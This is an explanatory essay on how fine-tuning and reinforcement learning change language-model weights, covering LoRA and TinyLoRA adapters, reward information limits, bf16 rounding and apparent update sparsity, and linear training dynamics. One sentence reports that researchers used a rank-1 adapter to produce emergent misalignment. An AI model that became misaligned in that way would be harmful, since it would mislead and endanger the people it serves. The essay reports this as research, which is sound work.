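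RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, but fine-tuning it to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing required training only 207 numbers. A similar task with about 363,000 pairs of questions required 774. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, required 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling as pretraining went on. They interpret intrinsic dimension as a description length, meaning that the more a model has learned about language, the less information must be added to specify a task.

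The 90% threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning scores 85% on a two-way choice, the target is 76.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so the short list has to recover only about three quarters of the gain over guessing. The change to each matrix will usually have full rank rather than low rank, because P spreads each of the few hundred numbers over all the weights.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, hypothesized that fine-tuning also needs only a low-rank change to each weight matrix. They adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and tested the model on turning questions into database queries. Accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning. They did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task, and wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly do better if the new task were in a different language from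 the pretraining data.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines tested this more systematically in 2025 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each condition. In supervised fine-tuning, high-rank adapters closely followed the loss curve of full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed it at first, but after a number of steps that depended on their rank, their loss fell more slowly.

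Storage capacity is a plausible reason. Earlier research put the capacity of neural networks at about 2 bits per parameter, and memorizing ordinary text takes roughly 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could hold about 6 million bits. If training memorized every token, about 6 million tokens would fill it. Learning general patterns takes less capacity than memorizing, so the adapter could run out of room at that point but won't necessarily.

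Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, checked the storage figure by training adapters on random tokens. These have no patterns to learn, so an adapter can only get better at predicting them by storing them. In a small model, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention layers, which move information between tokens. This fits Thinking Machines' finding that attention-only adapters learn less well even with the same number of parameters.

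In reinforcement learning, adapter rank hardly mattered. Rank-1 adapters matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and for Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder set. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reproduced Thinking Machines' result on SmolLM3-3B, with matching reward curves over 500 steps. Rewards in such runs are noisy, so these experiments could have missed small differences.

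The neural tangent kernel helps explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning start out alike. Let G and G′ be the gradients of an output with respect to one full weight matrix, on two inputs. In full fine-tuning, the kernel is the inner product of G and G′. At the start of LoRA training, it is the inner product of GAᵀ and G′Aᵀ, because only changes to B affect the output then. Multiplying by a random A preserves inner products on average, up to a constant, though with more noise at lower ranks. The two kernels therefore roughly agree if the adapters cover the layers with most of the weights. This argument applies only to the start of training and doesn't explain why the match should last for thousands of steps.

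### Counting the bits in a reward

Thinking Machines had expected the result for reinforcement learning, because of an argument about information. In the simplest algorithms of this kind, called policy gradient methods, the update from one answer is

G = S × (reward − average reward),

where S is the gradient of the log-probability of that answer. S depends only on the current model and on what it happened to write. The reward enters through a single number, so the update can't carry more information about what earns a reward than that number does. If answers are simply right or wrong, the limit is one bit per answer, however long the answer is.

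The run on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter's 3 million parameters could hold many times that. Thinking Machines also applied the calculation to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that learned from about 5.3 million answers, and predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its training.

A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per answer, and usually less. If the model earns the reward with probability p, the reward carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 10% or 90%, 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and zero when the model never succeeds, in which case it learns nothing. The essay *bits per sample* likewise puts the information from each reinforcement learning sample far below that of supervised learning for most of training. However, Thinking Machines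 notes that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract more from each attempt.

The bigger weakness is that the argument limits what the model learns about the reward, not how much its behavior changes. S may cover thousands of tokens, and a single reward makes all of them more or less likely.

Tan and colleagues illustrated the difference by training the same rank-4 adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, once with SFT and once with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Both versions reached about 94% accuracy. Compared with adapters trained on other additions, the SFT adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples and the GRPO adapter about 57. GRPO had scored 48,000 answers, so it was far below the ceiling. It could store some answers because the model already got most of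 them right, and each reward then reinforced the whole answer. In another task, they planted secret two-digit codes that appeared only in the target answers. SFT stored 92% of the codes' information, while GRPO stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly. The information that reinforcement learning can store in an adapter therefore depends heavily on what the base model already produces.

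### Thirteen parameters

If reinforcement learning needs so little capacity, even a rank-1 adapter may be far too big. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a smaller one, called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. TinyLoRA takes the strongest two pieces of each weight matrix and adds a new mixture of them:

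W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U holds the output directions of the two pieces, Σ their strengths, and V their input directions. The P's are fixed random 2-by-2 matrices. Only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trainable, and many weight matrices can share them. If all the weight matrices share a single v, the whole model has one trainable parameter.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The run scored about 90,000 answers, so its rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 parameters take up only 208 bits (26 bytes). Updates with few parameters can also help prove guarantees about performance on new problems, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on LoRA to do this.

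In a separate set of runs, they trained on harder problems and tested the model on six benchmarks, including competition mathematics.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

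On average, 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 gave 87% of it. But the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning here, against 76% in the other runs, probably because the prompt and the method of extracting answers differ. If so, much of the 15-point GSM8K gain in those other runs may come from learning to present answers in the expected way, and the harder benchmarks are better evidence.

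Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did much worse at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT must use capacity to fit every detail of the example solutions, including their wording, whereas a reward depends only on features that affect correctness. However, the two methods also trained on different text, since the SFT solutions came from another source and the model wrote its own during reinforcement learning. A fairer test would run SFT on the model's own correct answers, which could need far fewer parameters.

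### How much Qwen already knew

Thirteen parameters can't store much mathematical knowledge, so the base model must already have had nearly all it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that training changed the style of the answers, perhaps by making them longer, without changing what the model knew. The results also depend on the model family, since Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. With fewer than five parameters, Llama models barely improved.

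Qwen may have seen some of the test problems in pretraining. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training the Qwen model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The gains mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. Llama improved little or got worse, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between the two families.

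Memorization explains only part of this. On LiveMathBench, where *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only slight gains, the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned a better answer format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to rule out leaked answers. It trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data. The later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had written the answers, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. The best of 16 runs took the later version from 13.5% to 80%, but choosing that run requires knowing the right answers, so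 the averages are more informative.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so these gains confirm that the number of reward bits can't predict how much behavior will change. They also make the TinyLoRA result less surprising, since a few numbers may be enough to move a model toward a way of answering it already has. The most striking figures come from Qwen models on benchmarks that may have been in their training data, so the figures are weak evidence that 13 parameters would suffice for a new skill. Thinking Machines' result is less exposed to this problem. The company used Llama for two of its comparisons because of Qwen's mathematical pretraining, and it compared adapters with full fine-tuning of the same model.

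### When a higher rank makes training fail

The information argument shows that an adapter has enough capacity, but not that training will use it well or that extra capacity is harmless. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 hard mathematics problems and varied only the adapter's rank.

| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
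| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

They call the sudden drop rank collapse. Larger batches didn't prevent it. With the batch doubled from 64 to 128, rank 64 failed as well, falling to 8.7%, and a second random seed gave nearly the same figure. Each run made one pass through the problems, so larger batches also meant fewer training steps, but rank 8 still reached 64.0% under the same conditions. Scoring more answers per problem didn't prevent the collapse at rank 256 either.

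High rank alone can't explain the failure, because full fine-tuning puts no limit on rank and scored 77.3%. Kazakov and Javat also measured each update's effective rank, the number of directions that carry most of its length. It was 13.8 for the working rank-64 adapter and 18.0 for the failed rank-256 adapter, so the failed adapter used only a small part of its capacity, but its update was not unusually concentrated.

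Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, but its recipe differed in several ways. Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate at each rank, whereas Kazakov and Javat used one recipe for all ranks and acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the threshold. At their main batch size, every method also failed with a constant learning rate, which Thinking Machines used without trouble. Rank collapse is therefore better evidence about training stability than about how much rank reinforcement learning needs. It does mean that a theory based only on which updates an adapter can express will miss some failures, since a rank-128 adapter can express every update that a rank-64 adapter can.

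### Equal scores from different weights

Even when an adapter matches full fine-tuning on the training task, the two models may differ in other ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular value decompositions of weight matrices before and after supervised fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strong directions already in each matrix. LoRA often added "intruder dimensions", strong new directions unlike any of the old ones. In LLaMA2-7B, these appeared at ranks up to 256, but they were absent from a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048.

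These directions affect what the model retains from pretraining. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. Accuracy on the new task fell by 0.1%, while the damage to the model's predictions of pretraining text fell by a third. LoRA usually damaged these predictions less than full fine-tuning did, but with a high learning rate it damaged them more. Models with equal accuracy on the task therefore behaved differently on other text. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern may differ for reinforcement learning.

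### Few degrees of freedom, large and non-linear effects

A model with one trainable number is easy to study. A researcher can set the number to 20 different values, run a prompt at each, and draw a curve that shows how the model's response depends on it. If the curve is smooth enough to interpolate between those values, the researcher can predict the response to that prompt without assuming linearity. But this method is impractical for even 13 trainable numbers, because testing every combination of ten values for each would take 10 trillion runs.

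Restricting an update to a low rank doesn't limit its length. Hu and colleagues measured updates to one of GPT-3's attention matrices, which had a length of 61.95. The rank-4 update had a length of 6.91, which was 11% of the original matrix's length and almost twice the 3.57 of the rank-64 update. In the directions where the rank-4 update acted, the original matrix had a strength of only 0.32, so the update amplified them by a factor of more than 20. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA may amplify features that the base model had learned but not emphasized. This supports the elicitation view of post-training, but it also means the change can be very large in the few directions that matter.

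Low rank does not make the effect linear either. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 28 numbers in turn, all equal to 1, and fine-tuning adds one shared parameter v to each. The output is then (1 + v)²⁸ times the input. When v is 0.01, the true factor is 1.32 and the linear approximation gives 1.28, but when v is 0.1, the true factor is 14.4 and the approximation gives only 3.8. Real language models have features that limit such growth, but TinyLoRA does share its few parameters across many layers in this way.

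Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary training produces nearly full-rank updates, so the success of rank-1 adapters doesn't imply that ordinary updates are rank-1. Other studies found that a single direction accounts for most of the improvement from full training. These findings are compatible because a matrix can have full rank while one rank-1 component produces most of its useful effect. A rank-1 adapter can improve mathematics scores, and researchers have also used one to produce emergent misalignment.

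## How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Full training, unlike an adapter, can change every weight. Experiments have shown that reinforcement learning moves nearly all of them, but most of the movements are too small to register in the number format that developers use to store and run models. This is why Mukherjee and colleagues had earlier found that most stored weights stayed the same. Their finding therefore doesn't mean that a theorist can ignore most of the model.

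### Comparing models before and after training

Mukherjee and colleagues downloaded released models from Hugging Face and compared each model's weights with its base model's. They counted a weight as unchanged if the two values differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

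The paper uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, including methods such as DPO that learn from fixed pairs of answers. The training data seemed to matter more than the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on text unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged. Penalizing KL divergence from the base model made almost no difference (69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without). But most of these figures come from public models whose developers chose different settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the data.

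The changes were spread across nearly every weight matrix, and the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights mattered. They trained a model, noted which weights had changed, and repeated the run from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. They used DPO and PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps. The restricted PRIME run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the full run. The final weights of the restricted and full runs matched on 94.0% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. But by the same measure, a released PRIME model matches its own base model on 77.0% of its weights, so two runs from the same starting point can match on most weights because neither changed many of them.

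Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. When two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning updates a small, consistent subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### How bf16 hides small steps

The models in this comparison store their weights in bf16, which uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its power of two and seven for its fraction. The seven fraction bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps are narrower for small numbers. Between 1 and 2, neighboring values are 0.0078 apart. A weight of 0.02 lies between the powers of two 0.0156 and 0.0313, where neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart.

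Suppose each training step raises this weight by 0.000003, which is typical for Adam at a learning rate of 0.000003 because Adam usually moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. The stored value changes only when the true value has moved about half a gap, or 0.00006, which takes about 20 steps in the same direction. The same change would take one step for a weight of 0.0005 and about 325 steps for a weight of 0.3.

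Small steps can add up only if the training software stores the weights precisely enough to record them. Most software keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, called master weights, and rounds it to bf16 to run the model. Small steps accumulate in the master weights until the bf16 value changes. If the software keeps the weights only in bf16, rounding discards each small step, so the steps never add up, even if they all go in the same direction. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports this problem in models that control robots.

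### Evidence from 32-bit weights

If rounding causes the sparsity, few gradient entries should be zero, and few 32-bit weights should stay the same. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the gradient's entries were non-zero, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same. The size of the weights explains most of this difference. At the learning rate they used, a typical step is unlikely to change the stored value of a weight much larger than 0.0008, and about 95% to 98% of the weights were above that size.

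In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured changes in both the 32-bit and bf16 copies of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In five varieties of reinforcement learning, each step changed more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights. In one of these runs, 2.4% of the weights changed in a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision than bf16, and 0.07% changed in an 8-bit format. *AuroraRL* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3-8B, where only 1.27% of the weights that changed in 32-bit precision also changed in bf16.

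The most direct test is to change the number format and keep the rest of the training the same. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*, a paper mainly about forgetting. They found that 32-bit training produced models with identical performance but no update sparsity, so reinforcement learning doesn't need to leave most weights alone to work. Some of the original researchers have since adopted much of this explanation. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute the sparsity to tiny updates combined with rounding.

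Rounding also makes the near-full rank of the updates less informative, because it can raise an update's rank. For example, if changes are measured in units of the gap between stored values, the rank-1 update [0.4, 0.8; 0.8, 1.6] rounds to [0, 1; 1, 2], which has rank 2. In a large matrix, rounding errors act much like random noise, which has full rank.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows that a loose count of rank barely distinguishes a fine-tuning update from noise. In an SFT update to the small model SmolLM2-360M, 95.1% of the singular values were at least 1% as large as the largest one, compared with 99.6% in pure noise. With a cutoff of 10%, the shares were 45.8% for the update and 96.4% for noise. A nearly full rank by a loose count is therefore no evidence against the success of rank-1 adapters. Rounding is probably not the only source of high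 rank, since Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tested.

### One step and a whole run

The figures of about 99% describe single training steps, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after entire runs. If each step changed a random 1% of the stored weights, only about 2% would still be unchanged after 400 steps. Whole runs often leave far more unchanged, so the same weights must keep changing. *SparseRL-Sync* confirms this with its finding that, by the tenth step, 72% to 77% of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier step, whereas chance would give at most about 6%. Weight size probably explains part of the pattern, since a very small weight can take a new stored value at almost every step.

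The total change over a whole run also depends on whether successive steps go in the same direction. If they all did, 400 steps of 0.000003 would move the weight of 0.02 by 0.0012, or about ten gaps. If each step went up or down at random, the weight would typically end about 0.00006 from its starting point, which is barely enough to change the stored value. A weight with the same stored value before and after training may therefore have moved hundreds of times.

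Mukherjee and colleagues also compared versions of the PRIME model saved during training and found that about 72% of the weights never changed, 20% changed consistently, and 8% changed and then changed back. They described the 72% as untouched, but the comparison shows only that these weights had not moved far enough to change their stored values.

### A corrected count

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Path Not Taken*, that the original measurements could miss changes to small weights. Below about 0.002, neighboring bf16 values are closer together than the tolerance of 0.00001, so a weight could take a new stored value and still count as unchanged. Such small weights are the easiest for training to change. In the original study's appendix, lowering the tolerance to 0.00000001 reduced the unchanged share from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for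 another.

Zhu and colleagues instead treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.1% of the larger one. Different bf16 values are always more than 0.39% apart, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. The table gives some of their results.

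| Model after training | Type of training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT, mixed tasks | 2.8% |
| NV-ProRL-v2 (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| NV-ProRL (1.5B) | Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 53.8% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT, mathematics | 18.8% |
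| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 68.3% |
| UloRL-A3B (30B) | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 91.7% |

The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning remains after the correction, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) later found it too. But reinforcement learning doesn't always leave most weights unchanged. The two ProRL models were trained for unusually long, more than 3,000 steps, and more than 60% of their stored weights changed.

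DeepSeek-R1-Zero seems to contradict this, since training left 86% of its weights unchanged after even more steps. Mukherjee and colleagues took this as a sign that sparsity eventually levels off, but they measured R1-Zero with the old tolerance. For the other models in their appendix, the stricter tolerance lowered the unchanged share by anywhere from less than half a percentage point to almost 30, so the exact figure for R1-Zero could be much lower than 86%.

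The models also differ in size. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, while the ProRL models have 1.5 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to leave more of their weights unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. The number of training steps alone is therefore not enough to predict how many stored weights will change.

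### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three effects, which they call gates. The first, the KL anchor, limits the size of each step. On-policy training makes a model's own successful answers more likely, so one step changes its output probabilities only slightly. Suppose the KL divergence between the model after the step and the model before it is at most K. For a small step Δ, this divergence is approximately

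½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the weights. If this sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the update uses, the length of the step is at most about √(2K/μ). Dividing K by four therefore halves the limit.

Some algorithms explicitly penalize KL divergence. Others use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion. Zhu and colleagues show that clipping has a similar effect when steps are small. The bound limits each step but not the total of the steps over a whole run. Even the limit on each step may be weak, because many directions in a model with billions of weights may hardly affect its outputs. If an update uses such directions, μ is tiny and the bound allows a very long step.

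The second gate, model geometry, concerns where the update goes. Some singular directions of a pretrained weight matrix are much stronger than the rest. Standard matrix results show that a short update can't rotate these directions far if they are clearly stronger than the others, and can't change any direction's strength by more than the update's length. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly changes the matrix outside its strongest directions, where the model's behavior is less sensitive. But the matrix results hold for any short update, even a random one, so this claim about location depends on experiments.

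Some of those experiments don't rely on counting changed weights. Zhu and colleagues compared two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base that were about equally good at mathematics, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. SFT had rotated the strongest directions considerably more than reinforcement learning had. They also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts training in the strongest directions. Thinking Machines had suggested that such variants might improve on LoRA, but Zhu and colleagues' theory implied that they would not help reinforcement learning. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA, and training with it often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

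The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides small changes and makes a dense update look sparse. Zhu and colleagues think rounding amplifies, but does not cause, a bias in where training makes larger changes.

### Where the visible changes occur

To test whether different runs change the same weights, Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base with different data and reinforcement learning algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In one layer's query matrix, part of its attention mechanism, the average was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. If each run changed the same number of weights, about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, modestly more than the 60% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along particular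 rows or columns, which appeared early in training and persisted.

Rounding could produce some of this overlap by itself, because every run starts with the same small weights, and their stored values are the easiest to change. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict, while "principal weights", those that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, changed less often than chance. Principal weights are often large, so training may have moved them as far as other weights without changing their stored values.

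Zhu and colleagues tried to identify the cause by altering two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. In each layer, they rotated the attention value matrix and the output matrix, which acts on vectors produced with the value matrix, so that the two rotations canceled out and the model's outputs stayed exactly the same. In one of the layers, they also rearranged the attention heads, which are parallel parts of the layer. They then trained the altered model and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an unaltered model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high elsewhere.

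This shows that the location depends on how the weights represent the model's function, because the function was the same. Zhu and colleagues take it as strong evidence for the second gate, but rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the pair (0.3, 0.001) into roughly (0.213, 0.211). Two steps of 0.000003 can change the stored value of the 0.001 weight, whereas each rotated weight needs more than 160 steps. Rearranging heads also moves weights to new positions, so overlap would fall even if training changed the same heads in the same way. A better test of the second gate would undo the rotation and then compare how far the weights moved in 32-bit precision.

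### How few weights need to change

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) found in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* that training a small random selection of weights can work as well as training all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment, which trained only a subnetwork, had seemed to show that a few particular weights were responsible for the improvement. Adewuyi and colleagues trained only 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Across 20 random selections that shared almost no weights, nearly all the runs matched or exceeded the performance of full training. Performance fell sharply when they trained 0.01% of the weights or less, and runs that trained only a subset collapsed more often than runs that trained every weight.

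The linearized model suggests why this can work. With Adam, a step's first-order effect on the training objective is roughly the learning rate times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over the trained weights. Adewuyi and colleagues trained 1% of the weights with a learning rate 100 times higher, so the two factors cancel. However, if each trained weight moves by about the learning rate, a step restricted to those weights is about ten times as long as a full one.

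The training algorithm can also change the count without changing performance much. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and plain gradient descent only about 0.01%, but average accuracy on six benchmarks was almost the same (55.6% and 55.8%), so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much the model has learned. They suggest that AdamW enlarges many tiny updates enough to survive rounding. They still used the old tolerance, so the true percentages of changed weights may be higher.

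Sparsity is still useful in engineering. If a model runs in bf16, a weight change lost to rounding doesn't affect its outputs until later steps make the change large enough to alter the rounded value. Miahi and Belilovsky therefore kept copies of a model synchronized during training by sending only the bf16 values that had changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each transfer from 14 GB to about 140 MB, and the copies remained exact.

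For a theory of post-training, the small size of the steps matters more than the number of unchanged weights, because the linearized model's accuracy depends on how far the weights move. But many small steps can still add up to a large change. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 3,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight by about 0.003, which is a sixth of the median weight size in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The visible changes also occur in repeatable locations, so researchers can predict which stored weights are likely to change, but this doesn't let them predict how the model's behavior will change.

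## Straight-line training paths in reinforcement learning

Successive steps of RLVR move a model's weights in similar enough directions that researchers can extrapolate from early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The extrapolated models often score about as well as fully trained ones. It is less clear why this works and how much of the finished model it predicts.

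### The strongest component of an update

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, used the singular value decomposition to write the update to each weight matrix as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the strengths σ running from largest to smallest. They kept only the first term, enlarged it until it was as long as the whole of ΔW, and added it to the base model. For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the result had on average 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks.

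The paper describes this as more than 99% of the gain, but the figure is a ratio of two accuracies. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the base model already has a ratio of 75%, and a ratio of 99.17% still means recovering about 97% of the gain.

This is compatible with the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, because rank counts every component with non-zero strength, however weak. An update with one component of strength 5 and 600 components of strength 1 has rank 601. Its length is √(25 + 600) = 25, so its strongest component is a fifth as long as the whole update. Updates from reinforcement learning look much like this. In one of Cai and colleagues' runs, the strongest component had 19.3% of the update's length. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also reports one strong component followed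 by a long tail of weaker ones that together make up most of the update.

A component with 19.3% of the whole update's length has to be enlarged about fivefold to match it, and Ye and colleagues note that the component would otherwise be too weak to have much effect. Cai and colleagues found that several of the next-strongest components improved reasoning when they tested each one alone. The trained model's improvement therefore probably comes from many components with similar effects, and the strongest one can substitute for the others once it is enlarged.

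Supervised fine-tuning did not show this pattern. The table compares it with reinforcement learning and with two kinds of distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. The last column gives the model's accuracy with only the top component, as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training method | Average length of update | Length of top component, relative to update | MATH-500 accuracy kept |
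|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

SFT's 2.5% score is far too low to be explained only by the gains lying in other components. The base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, could already solve many of these problems, and it scored 62% after just 5% of a reinforcement learning run. Adding the enlarged SFT component must therefore have destroyed abilities the base model had. That component had to be enlarged about 13-fold, and the full SFT update was already about a thousand times as long as the reinforcement learning update.

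Shorter updates preserved more accuracy in every case. Cai and colleagues attribute the contrast to on-policy training, which they think reinforces directions already present in the base model, but the size of the updates could also explain much of it. A fairer comparison would search for the best enlargement for each method.

The top component seems to work largely by changing how an answer begins. Cai and colleagues had the model with only this component write the first 20 tokens, then let the base model continue. Accuracy approached that of the fully trained model. This fits the elicitation view, since the base model did the rest of the reasoning.

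### Forecasting from early checkpoints

Cai and colleagues also report that the top component evolves linearly during training. Their evidence is an average R² of 0.914 when they related its direction u₁ at each checkpoint to that checkpoint's accuracy. R² is 1 when a line fits perfectly and 0 when it does no better than a constant. But u₁ has thousands of entries, and a run usually has far fewer checkpoints, so this method can fit almost any data well. With 200 checkpoints and 4,096 random entries in each u₁, it would give an R² of about 0.95.

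Forecasts are a better test of this finding. AlphaRL, which Cai and colleagues built on it, fits the relation to early checkpoints and solves for the update that should reach the finished model's accuracy. After 40% of a DAPO run, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 46.3% on six benchmarks. AlphaRL raised this to 53.3%, nearly matching the full run's 53.4%. With two other algorithms, it closed 66% and 47% of the remaining gap to the full run's accuracy. It also raised the win rate in Kuhn poker, a simple card game, from 43% to 59%, compared with 65% after full training.

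One drawback is that AlphaRL measures accuracy relative to the finished model, whose accuracy developers would have to guess in a real forecast.

### Straight lines in weights and outputs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training, leaving out weights that never changed. The median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across twelve reinforcement learning runs, which covered models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, three main algorithms, and both reasoning and instruction-following data. The only other run, which used SFT, had a median of 0.43.

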